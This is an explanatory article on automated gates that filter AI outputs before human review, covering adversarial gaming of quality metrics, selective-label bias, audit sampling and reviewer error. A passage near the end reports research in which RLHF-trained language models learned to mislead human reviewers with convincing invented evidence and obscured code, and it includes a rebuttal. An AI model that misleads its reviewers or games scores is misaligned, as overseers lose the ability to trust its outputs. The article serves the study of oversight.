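No-reference metrics for pictures learn from viewers' ratings in much the same way. Search engines such as Microsoft's Bing have used image quality to help rank results. In *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023) tested 15 such metrics on pictures and video that they had altered, using nine methods, to raise the scores without improving the picture. They put all the metrics on a common scale, with unaltered pictures scoring between 0 and 1.

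Every metric was vulnerable, but to very different degrees. The average score rose by 0.10 for MANIQA, by 0.17 for NIMA, and by 2.59 for FPR, which is more than twice the range of ordinary scores. Agreement with viewers did not reliably predict resistance. In an earlier comparison, MDTVSFA had agreed with viewers the best of these metrics, but its score rose by 0.28, and the scores of six others rose less.

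Scores can also diverge from quality when nobody intends to cheat. Some video encoders have a setting that adjusts the video to raise its score on VMAF, a learned metric. Antsiferova and colleagues warn that this can make the video look worse. In a 2021 comparison, the encoders that scored highest on VMAF were not the ones viewers rated highest. VMAF compares the video with the original, so having a reference doesn't fully prevent this problem.

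*Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 defences for seven of these metrics. On 1,000 ordinary photographs, the metrics had an average rank correlation of 0.75 with people's ratings, which fell to 0.45 after alterations by 14 methods. Mirroring each picture before scoring it brought the correlation back to 0.71, but it was only 0.36 when the alterations were designed to account for the mirroring. A form of JPEG compression was the best defence against alterations designed around the defence in use, with a correlation of 0.65.

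Some defences are more elaborate and mathematically guarantee that small changes to a picture can't alter its score much. Two of them kept the correlation at 0.76, but they need a lot of computation, and the researchers tried them on only ten pictures for each method of alteration. Gushchin and colleagues conclude that no defence works in every situation.

In both benchmarks, the researchers checked the altered pictures with simple formulas and did not ask people to rate them again, so the correlations compare the new scores with ratings of the original pictures. The alterations were also designed to exploit each metric's weak points, and picking the best of 128 ordinary photographs would exploit them much less effectively. The results matter most for systems that train or adjust their outputs to raise a score.

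Metrics for speech enhancement, which removes noise from recordings, often learn from listeners' ratings and could have the same weakness. It may be much larger or smaller than it is for pictures, so a developer would need listening tests on the recordings selected using the metric.

### Which remedies help?

Combining many different metrics worked best in Kovacs and colleagues' study. Each metric ranked the 128 candidate translations, and the system chose the candidate with the best average rank. The most successful combination used every metric whose licence allows commercial use, including neural metrics and others that only count shared words or letters. Human raters found its choices significantly better than ordinary translations overall, and it had the best results in every language pair except English to Hindi.

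The table gives the average penalty for errors in each category of text, so lower numbers are better. The "MetricX pair" combines two versions of one metric. The no-reference version narrowed the 128 candidates to 32, and the other then chose among them.

| Text | Ordinary translation | CometKiwi (2023) | MetricX pair | Many different metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, news | 1.95 | 3.74 | 2.05 | 2.16 |
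| English to German, reviews | 3.66 | 4.07 | 3.09 | 2.81 |
| English to German, social media | 1.29 | 1.87 | 1.65 | 1.04 |
| English to German, speech | 3.59 | 3.83 | 2.61 | 2.88 |
| Chinese to English, news | 3.56 | 4.16 | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| Chinese to English, reviews | 2.28 | 2.62 | 2.39 | 2.06 |
| Chinese to English, manuals | 1.70 | 2.21 | 2.76 | 1.58 |

The group of many metrics beat ordinary translation in five of the seven categories, while the MetricX pair did so in only two. With samples this small, some individual results could be luck, but the pattern makes sense because two versions of one metric are likely to share more mistakes than different metrics are. In the seller example, MetricX and XCOMET-XXL gave high scores to the false claim that the item was out of stock, while CometKiwi and COMET-22 scored it below the ordinary translation.

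Using one metric to choose outputs and another to evaluate them is much less reliable. When developers chose translations with the no-reference MetricX, scores on six other neural metrics improved, although people judged the translations worse than ordinary ones. Most of these metrics were trained on similar ratings. Scores on chrF, a very different metric, didn't improve, but chrF can be wrong in the other direction because it gives lower scores to good translations that use different words from the reference. A developer who sees neural metric scores rise and chrF scores fall can't tell from the scores alone which are right.

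Kovacs and colleagues suggest collecting human ratings of the outputs a metric chooses and training a new metric on them. This would correct some of the original metric's mistakes, but it is expensive, and the new metric might work only for the system and selection method that produced those outputs.

Human checks are the most direct remedy, but a check of random candidates would have missed the problem with CometKiwi, because the errors became more common only after selection. One rater may also not be enough. For English to Russian in the 2025 contest, where disastrous translations were rare, a second annotator had an F1 score of only 13% for finding the ones the first had marked. A company that wants to know how often its gate picks a disastrous translation would need several people to read the same outputs and agree on what counts as disastrous.

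## How does a gate hide its own mistakes, and how can they be found?

Reviewers label only the outputs a gate passes to them, so their labels can't reveal which outputs it wrongly withheld. Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidate proofs, of which 100 are valid. A shortlisting gate passes 60 valid and 90 invalid proofs to reviewers and discards the other 850. The reviewers find that 40% of the proofs they read are valid, but they never see the 40 valid proofs that the gate discarded.

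A gate that rejected no valid proofs could send reviewers the same mixture. If only 60 of the 1,000 proofs had been valid, and the gate had passed all of them along with 90 invalid ones, the false-rejection rate would have been zero instead of 40%, but reviewers would have read the same number of valid and invalid proofs.

Exception review has the opposite problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers to customers are wrong, and the gate flags 60 of them along with 90 right ones. Reviewers correct those 60 errors and don't know about the other 40, which are among the 850 answers released unread, so 4.7% of the unread answers are wrong. Unlike a discarded proof, a wrong answer may come to light when a customer complains, though people notice a wrong price sooner than wrong tax advice.

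### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem when they measure the accuracy of a screening test. They need a definitive test, such as a biopsy, to know who has the disease, but doctors mostly perform it on patients who screened positive. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes named the resulting error "verification bias" in 1983 and published a correction for it.

*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an example with 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a disease. A screening test detects 80 of them and wrongly flags 90 healthy people. Doctors verify all 170 positive results but only 83 of the 830 negative ones, and find the disease in 2 of those 83. Among verified patients, the test seems to have detected 80 of 82 cases, or 98%, but it actually detected 80 of 100, or 80%.

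The correction scales up the results from each group:

share of cases detected = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people who tested positive and negative, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of verified people in each group who have the disease. In the example, n₁p₁ is 80 and n₀p₀ is 830 × 2/83 = 20, which gives the correct 80%. For a shortlisting gate, n₁ is the number of outputs it passed, n₀ is the number it discarded, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of human-checked outputs in each group that are valid. The result is one minus the false-rejection rate.

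The formula assumes that, among people with the same test result, the verified ones are typical of the rest, which often isn't true. Alonzo describes a study of 487 hospital patients with chest pain who had a heart scan. Doctors gave the definitive test to 62.5% of those with a positive scan and 6.9% of those with a negative one. The scan seemed to detect 74% of cases of heart disease before correction and 24% after. But more than half of the verified patients with negative scans had the disease, perhaps because doctors chose the ones who looked most ill. If so, 24% is too low. Without any assumption about the unverified patients, the data are compatible with anything from 10% to 83%.

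The correction has almost no data to use if nearly everyone who screens negative goes unverified. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, analysed a prostate cancer study in which 221 men had negative results on three screening tests. Only one of them had a biopsy, and he had it because separate software had marked a lesion on his scan. Day and colleagues recommend giving the definitive test to a random sample of people who screen negative.

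### Selective labels

Machine-learning researchers call the wider problem "selective labels", after a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, *The Selective Labels Problem*. Its main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them, so a developer has no outcomes for the people the judge kept in jail.

A judge may also notice things that the case file doesn't record. Two defendants with identical files can then differ in risk, so the one the judge released is a poor guide to the one who stayed in jail. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) classifies this as data "missing not at random", a problem that adjusting for the recorded facts can't fix.

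An automatic gate rejects outputs on their score alone, so the developer knows exactly why each one was rejected. But a fixed threshold leaves every discard without a label. Standard corrections give extra weight to labelled cases that resemble the missing ones, and here there may be no such cases. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that these corrections often fail even without hidden factors. A developer can get some of the missing labels by asking people to read a random sample of discards, an option courts lack because they can't release defendants at random to see what happens.

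Missing labels also distort comparisons between gates. If a new score would pass proofs that the old one discarded, nobody knows whether those proofs are valid, so a test on the existing labels can't count the valid ones in the new score's favor. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data for judging a new system come from the system it is meant to improve.

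### Retraining on what passed

Developers often retrain a scorer on reviewers' latest verdicts. If those verdicts cover only the outputs that passed the gate, retraining can make the gate's mistakes permanent. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that such retraining can move a model as far from the right one as the model's settings allow, even if the inputs never change.

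Their proof uses a small example, restated here with proofs as the candidates. Every candidate is valid, but 90% are long and 10% are short. The scorer has a single setting, which raises the scores of short proofs and lowers those of long ones by the same amount. The gate passes any proof with a score of at least zero. With labels for all the proofs, retraining would set it to zero, and everything would pass. But if the setting starts even slightly above zero, reviewers see only short proofs, all of them valid. Retraining on these pushes the setting to its maximum, and the gate keeps discarding the long proofs, which make up 90% of the valid ones.

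Resetting the threshold can also entrench a mistake. Suppose the team in the first example wants half of the proofs it reads to be valid. From its labels, it finds that a higher threshold would pass 45 valid and 45 invalid proofs, so it raises the threshold. The share of valid proofs among those it reads rises from 40% to 50%, but the number of valid proofs lost also rises, from 40 to 55. The team can count the 15 extra losses from its old labels, but it can't tell how many valid proofs a lower threshold would recover, because it has no labels for proofs below the old threshold.

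In exception review, confident errors never become training examples. If a chatbot confidently quotes a shop's old returns period, its answers skip review, so the scorer gets no training examples that mark them as wrong.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose setting limits on how likely each unlabelled output is to be valid, then retraining on the worst case within those limits. In a simulation of bank lending, this did almost as well as retraining with every label. With narrower limits, the method stays closer to the right model. Labels from outputs that passed in earlier rounds can help narrow the limits, but only under an assumption about how much the chance of being valid can vary.

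### Audit samples

Reviewers can audit a random sample of the outputs the gate withheld, which gives direct evidence of what it missed without such an assumption. Even a small audit can expose a bad gate. In the first example, a random sample of 50 discards would have about a 92% chance of including at least one of the 40 lost proofs.

It takes much more reading to show that a gate is good. Suppose reviewers read 300 random discards and find none valid. They can then say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of all discards are valid, because if 1% were valid, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Out of 100,000 discards, up to 1,000 could therefore be valid. If the gate had passed 1,000 valid outputs, its false-rejection rate could be anything from zero to 50%. To lower the limit to 100 valid discards, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 and find none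 valid.

When valid discards are rare, estimates also depend heavily on chance. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example in which 400 of 500 patients have a normal scan and 40 of those 400 have a biopsy. If five of the biopsies find cancer, the corrected estimate of the share of cancers the scan detects is 57%. With two it is 77%, with one 87%, and with none 100%. They also re-examined a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected figure of 100%, which a single missed case would have reduced to 70%.

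Sampling by score band makes better use of reviewers' time, because valid discards are usually more common just below the threshold. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 discards scored just below it, and reviewers read 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 90,000. They find 40 valid outputs in the first group and one in the second. Inverse-probability weighting estimates the total by counting each valid output as one divided by its chance of selection. That chance was 1 in 10 in the first group and 1 in 90 in the second, so the 40 valid outputs count as 10 each and the other one counts as 90. The estimate is 40 × 10 + 90, or 490 valid discards.

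If 490 is the true number, this method has a typical error of about 107. A simple random sample of 2,000 would have a typical error of about 155 and would need about 4,100 readings to match the banded sample. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scored band, where finding one more valid output would add 90 to the estimate. The weights work only if every discard has some chance of selection, and an audit of only the near misses would miss valid outputs that the scorer rates very badly.

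### Elusion tests in legal review

Lawyers have long used audit samples to check for missed documents. In a large lawsuit, one side may have to search a collection for documents relevant to the case. Software ranks the collection by a learned score, and lawyers read down the ranking until they decide to stop, which is shortlisting with a movable threshold. Elusion is the share of unread documents that are relevant, and an elusion test estimates it from a random sample of the unread documents. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the lawyers have found, or one minus the false-rejection rate.

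Early tests often used a sample of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls the field's attachment to this number an "odd fixation". Among a million unread documents, two percentage points is 20,000.

Low elusion doesn't guarantee high recall. In an example from *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, an association of legal document specialists, reviewers sample 1,078 documents from the unread pile and find 3 relevant ones. The pile could therefore contain 60 to 810 relevant documents. The team has already found about 4,000, so its recall is between 83% and 99%. If it had found only 400, the same sample would have put its recall between 33% and 87%.

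Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a manual for review software, recommends sampling from all the documents, whatever their rank, to estimate recall as well as elusion. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the unread pile can overestimate recall. One reason is that the sample misses any relevant documents that lawyers read but marked as irrelevant.

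Repeating a test until it passes makes it unreliable. Some teams stop reviewing when a sample of unread documents contains nothing relevant, and otherwise read more and test again. If 1% of the unread documents are relevant, a sample of 300 has a 5% chance of containing none. If that share stays near 1%, a team that tests ten times has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that such rules are biased because the process is more likely to stop after a lucky sample.

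Their alternative sets the stopping point in advance. People first read random documents until they have found a set number of relevant ones, and separate reviewers then work down the ranking. To be 95% confident of 80% recall, the reviewers must continue until they have found 14 of 14 sampled relevant documents, 45 of 50, or 135 of 158. If they had found only 80% of all relevant documents, the chance that they had found all 14 would be 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%.

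Building the sample takes a lot of reading when relevant documents are rare. In one category of news articles that Lewis and colleagues tested, finding each relevant article at random meant reading about 410 irrelevant ones. But a small sample can lead to more work overall. If the sample contains only 14 relevant documents and the reviewers have to find all of them, one that the software ranks very low can force them to read almost everything. In another category, the longest of 100 simulated reviews took 14 times as much work with a sample of 14 as with one of 30.

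### Screening for systematic reviews

Medical researchers face a similar decision when they write a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question. A database search may return thousands of records, and software ranks them so people can read the most promising first. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, \`Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, tested 15 rules for when to stop reading on 81 collections that people had already screened in full.

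A common rule is to stop after a fixed number of irrelevant records in a row. Across the settings tested, this found an average of 34% of the relevant records. Repke and colleagues suggest that rankings often get stuck, so reviewers find no relevant studies for a while and then come across a new cluster of them.

Only one rule, CMH, never stopped before reaching its target. It calculates how likely the observed results would be if the review had missed its recall target, and stops when that becomes improbable enough. According to *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, which introduced the rule in 2020, it works however bad the ranking is, and a bad ranking only reduces the time saved. It stops late, though. With a 95% recall target, people read about a third of the records they could have skipped. (One of Repke's co-authors also helped to devise CMH.)

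Many published reviews give readers no way to judge this risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) examined 96 reviews that had excluded records automatically. Of these, 57 did not report their stopping rule, and only seven discussed possible biases or limitations.

Researchers now also use language models to exclude records. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Continuous glucose monitoring for diabetes prevention in adults with prediabetes*, had Claude Sonnet 5 screen 436 records, and it excluded 339 as ineligible. They later read a random 100 of these and found that the model had wrongly excluded two, one of which they added to the review. At the same rate, the 239 records they didn't read would include about five more mistakes. They also read 100 of the 221 records that the model excluded after a later search, and found no mistakes. They reported that the error rate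 in this second group could still be as high as 3.6%, or about eight records.

An audit that finds no errors can also be too small to be reassuring. For *Effects of Second-Generation Long-Acting Injectable Antipsychotics on Brain Structure in Schizophrenia* (2026), reviewers checked 66 of the 663 records that a model had marked for exclusion, and agreed with every one. At the usual 95% confidence level, as many as 27 of the 663 could still have been marked wrongly, which is more than the 24 records the model had passed to the reviewers.

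Direct tests of language models give mixed results. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* (2026), three models had recalls between 77% and 100% on five reviews. Each review had only 20 to 70 eligible studies, and even a model that finds all 20 could have a true recall of 86%. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (2026) reported recalls of 67.5% and 80% for two other models and concluded that both were too low for excluding studies without human checks. For *Polyunsaturated Fatty Acid Supplementation in Multiple Sclerosis Management* (2026), a person checked every exclusion, which is safer than an audit but loses much of the time the gate was supposed to save.

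### Cost, human error and rare disasters

Audits can use up the time a gate is meant to save, but some projects may not need to find everything. In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) propose that reviewers stop reading once the evidence settles the question. They tested this on 135 sets of studies of medical tests, asking whether each test's accuracy was above or below a threshold. For false-positive rates, their better rule saved 85% of the reading and matched the conclusion from the full evidence 97% of the time, even though it found only 31% of the relevant studies.

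For sensitivity, the share of sick people a test detects, their rule did worse than an older one. It saved 74% of the reading and agreed with the full evidence 93% of the time, compared with 75% and 98% for the older rule. The approach also suits only questions that part of the evidence can answer. A mathematician looking for the one valid proof in a pile can't stop early just because the average proof is clearly wrong.

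Reviewers also make mistakes. *Causes of mortality in humanitarian crises requiring coordinated response* cites evidence that one person screening abstracts alone may miss about 13% of eligible studies. A miss rate like that has little effect on an audit that finds no valid outputs. If a reviewer finds none in 300 discards, the upper limit on the share of valid discards rises only from 1% to about 1.1%. Wrongly accepting bad outputs is a bigger problem when good ones are rare. If 0.1% of discards are valid and a reviewer wrongly accepts 0.5% of the others, an audit of 3,000 will turn up about 3 valid outputs and 15 false alarms. A second reviewer can correct this by checking only those 18 outputs.

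Rare but severe errors are harder to find. If one released answer in 50,000 is dangerous, an audit of 3,000 has only a 6% chance of including one. Developers can sample more heavily where an error would do the most harm, such as answers about children's medicine doses, and then weight the results to keep the estimate of the overall error rate correct. But to show with 95% confidence that dangerous answers are rarer than one in 50,000, reviewers would have to read about 150,000 answers without finding a dangerous one. If even that rate would be unacceptable, having a person read every answer of the riskiest kind, whatever its score, may be more practical.

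## What does a pre-sorted queue do to the people reviewing it?

A gate's mistakes do less harm if reviewers catch them. Most of the calculations so far have assumed that they do, but reviewers miss faults too. How many they miss depends partly on how common faults are in the queue, whether reviewers can see the score, and which faults the gate has already removed.

### Rare faults

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered displays, somewhat like airport X-rays, for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). How often each kind of target appears also matters. In data described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are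 Most Likely to Be Missed*, game players searching for 78 kinds of illegal item found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Specialists may do the same. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 without cancer to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the radiologists' usual cases had cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

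The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the rarity of cancer, because the radiologists knew that the second session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, since no patient's treatment depended on the result. An earlier laboratory study of radiologists (Gur and colleagues, 2003) found that rarity had no significant effect on AUROC. The two results are compatible, because readers who rank images as well as before but want stronger evidence before reporting a cancer will miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms with the same AUROC.

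Fleck and Mitroff found a weaker effect when people could correct themselves. They had twenty young adults look for a tool among up to 18 objects, and let half of the participants press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

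Many of the misses were therefore slips, in which people saw the tool just after pressing "absent". They answered in under three seconds on average, while a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Someone who spends an hour on a proof should make few slips of this kind, but could still lose concentration. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that were either rare or common, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

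Reviewing AI output is more like judging one item at a time than searching a cluttered picture. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students decided whether individual blood cells were cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. Majority votes of seven students missed slightly more. Voting helps when each person is usually right, but when most people miss a particular cell, the majority vote will usually miss it too.

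A more accurate gate can still reduce the number of faults that get through, even if reviewers miss a larger share of those in their queue. Suppose reviewers miss faults at the rates in the mammogram study. In a queue of 1,000 outputs of which 500 are faulty, they miss 60. If a better scorer cuts the number of faulty outputs in the queue to 10, they miss 3. But a developer who had tested the reviewers on a half-faulty set would overestimate them, expecting them to miss only about one of the 10.

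Exception review can even make reviewers more alert, because it concentrates the faults. In the earlier example with 10,000 outputs, 5% of all outputs were wrong, compared with 30% of those in the queue. People who audit the outputs a gate withheld can become less alert, because what they are looking for is usually rare.

### Visible scores

Developers often show reviewers the score as well as the output. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. It also describes an experiment in which people anchored on a displayed score. Their decisions did not become more accurate, and racial disparities in those decisions widened in some conditions.

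A displayed confidence level can help or mislead people, depending on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, shown with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right half the time, more often than most participants were on their own.

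On eight puzzles, the AI's advice came with high confidence when it was right and low confidence when it was wrong, and people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven others, the pattern was reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. People often gave up right answers for wrong advice that came with high confidence, and they usually ignored right advice that came with low confidence. Everyone saw the same advice on the same puzzles, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap.

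Overstated confidence can sometimes improve people's decisions. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) describes experiments with four tasks, such as dating paintings and detecting sarcasm. For about half of the participants, the researchers exaggerated the AI's confidence, for example from 70% to 80%. Those participants were about 2 to 6 percentage points more accurate than the others. The AI was better at the tasks than the participants were, but they tended to ignore its advice unless its stated confidence was high.

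The two experiments changed different properties of the score. Raising a score from 70% to 80% harms calibration but can leave the ranking of the answers intact. Fregosi and colleagues' seven puzzles reversed the ranking, so that high confidence meant a wrong answer. Exaggeration also helped because people did better when they deferred to a better-informed adviser. A reviewer's job is to catch the system's mistakes, and one who simply follows the score adds nothing to what the gate already does.

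The likely harm depends on the type of gate. In shortlisting, every output in the queue has a high score, so showing the score may lead reviewers to accept faulty outputs. In exception review, the scores are low, and reviewers may reject or rewrite outputs that were fine. Neither experiment involved checking long texts or programs, where reviewers have evidence beyond the score but must do more work to find it.

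### Faults that look right

A gate is likely to remove obvious faults first. Suppose a system produces 200 faulty outputs, 100 with obvious faults and 100 with subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious faults and 40% of the subtle ones. Without a gate, they catch 130 of the 200, or 65%. If a shortlisting gate discards 90 of the obvious faults and 20 of the subtle ones, reviewers catch 41 of the remaining 90, or 46%.

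The gate still helps, since the number of faulty outputs that people accept falls from 70 to 49. But a developer who assumed that reviewers would keep catching 65% of faulty outputs would expect them to accept only about 32.

Training can also make the faults in outputs harder to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small language models on scores that predicted human approval. Reviewers then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five people had three minutes to check each answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program.

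For the programs, the training score was a pass or fail on the two simplest tests for each exercise, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. This score correlated with a reviewer's verdict almost as strongly as another reviewer's verdict did (0.59 compared with 0.63).

| Task and source of the training score | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
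|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, people's judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences between chatbot answers | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs barely became more correct. Reviewers worked at least as hard on the programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. The programs had become harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. Wrong answers to the questions came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the wrong outputs misled reviewers far less often.

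Other researchers dispute how far this applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training code had major bugs and cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model couldn't learn to be right on those examples, so it could gain only by being persuasive. When they fixed the bugs and used a newer model in the general-preferences setting, one of the three, training appeared to make the answers much more accurate. They acknowledge in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* that their evidence is not comprehensive.

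The bugs weaken the claim that standard training teaches models to mislead. They matter less for the question of what reviewers can catch, because people did accept more of the wrong answers. A similar situation arises at a gate when a model can't solve a problem and the score favours whichever wrong answer looks best. But picking among finished outputs changes them less than training does. Wen and colleagues didn't test this kind of selection, so the size of the effect for a best-of-n gate is unknown.

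People can miss convincing faults even when a system hasn't pre-sorted the outputs. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct code, visible failures or silent defects. Those who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

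### How many cases to refer

If reviewers make mistakes, a gate can send them too many cases. Chow's rule assumes that a review costs money but always gives the right answer. When reviewers can be wrong, referring a case to one helps only if the reviewer is less likely than the system to get it wrong.

In the table, an AI system sorts 1,000 scans into five groups of 200, from least to most certain. Doctors also find the first groups harder, but their accuracy varies less than the system's. The last column shows the total errors by doctors and the system if doctors read that group and every group above it.

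| Group of 200 scans | System's error rate | Doctors' error rate | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least certain | 40% | 25% | 140 |
| Second | 25% | 18% | 126 |
| Third | 12% | 13% | 128 |
| Fourth | 6% | 9% | 134 |
| Most certain | 2% | 7% | 144 |

The system alone would make 170 errors and the doctors alone 144. The best arrangement sends the doctors 400 scans. Beyond that, each referral replaces the system's decision with a slightly worse one from a doctor.

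In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024) found this pattern with ultrasound images of ovarian tumours. The images came from 3,652 patients at 20 centres, and laboratory analysis of the tissue had established each diagnosis. Sixty-six doctors had assessed the cases, with about 14 assessing each one. The researchers trained seven kinds of AI model and calculated what would happen if doctors decided the cases on which a model was least certain.

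With a suitable threshold, every combination of doctors and AI did better than either alone. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the combination improved the F1 score by about 4% and took 75% less of the doctors' time. But performance fell once referrals passed a certain number.

The best share of cases for doctors to decide depended on the score. On familiar data, one method worked best when doctors decided 40% of the cases, and another when they decided only 5%. The models needed more help from doctors at new hospitals, and Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold set on the original data may not suit a new setting. Each reported peak is the best point on a curve, so luck may make it look slightly too good.

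The study used assessments that doctors had already made, so none of them had worked through a queue of only the hardest cases, knowing that the AI had been unsure about each one. They might have done better with such a queue, because cancers may be more common in it, or worse, because a run of difficult cases is tiring. The best share of cases to refer could therefore be higher or lower in practice.

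Similar differences appear among AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The second system therefore gave reviewers almost a quarter less work, which a developer comparing only accuracy would have missed.

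### Countermeasures

Hiding the score until reviewers have made a first judgement is a simple precaution, but it doesn't remove automation bias. Everyone in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment answered alone first, and many still switched to wrong advice when it was presented confidently. The experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it can't show how much answering first helped.

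Hiding the score may not be enough if reviewers know that only low-scored outputs reach the queue, because they can infer that each output they see scored low. Mixing in the audit sample without marking it would make that inference less certain.

A second countermeasure is to plant known faults so that faults seem more common. Airport security software in many countries similarly projects fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays had a T. When the researchers mixed 50 extra displays with a T into 250 ordinary ones and showed the students the answer after each extra display, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no significant increase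 in false alarms.

The planted targets have to resemble the real ones. When people looked for both T and O, planting a letter helped in proportion to how often it was planted. This is a serious limitation for AI output, because planting invented citations may make reviewers better at spotting invented citations but not at noticing a missing condition in a proof. Faults found in audits would be better to plant, though they can't represent kinds of fault that nobody has found yet. The method also takes time. In Becker and colleagues' study, one in six of the displays that students searched was planted.

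Results from more realistic settings are mixed. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that newly trained airport screeners detected more weapons in a set of bags where weapons were common, and that the improvement lasted when weapons became rare again. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of experiments that tested seven methods. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases didn't lead to more cancers being detected than having two people read each case.

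Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment closer to the work of reviewing a queue. On a commercial platform, 290 people competed for prizes by labelling blood cells, 20% of which were cancerous. A third of the images had known answers, which the platform revealed after each response. When cancerous cells made up half of these known images instead of 20%, people missed fewer of the cancerous cells among the other images but raised more false alarms.

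Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers also helped. When 20% of the known images showed cancerous cells, majority votes of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells among the rest, while averages of nine people's probabilities missed far fewer. Epping and colleagues then used the known images to correct the probabilities, much as a developer recalibrates a model's score. Correcting only the individual estimates increased the misses and left the averages too low. In one example, when the average was between 29% and 43%, about three-quarters of the cells were cancerous. Correcting the averages as well cut the misses to about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of the other cells.

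A better display may mostly make reviewers feel more confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they read a log of an AI agent's steps. A new design that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

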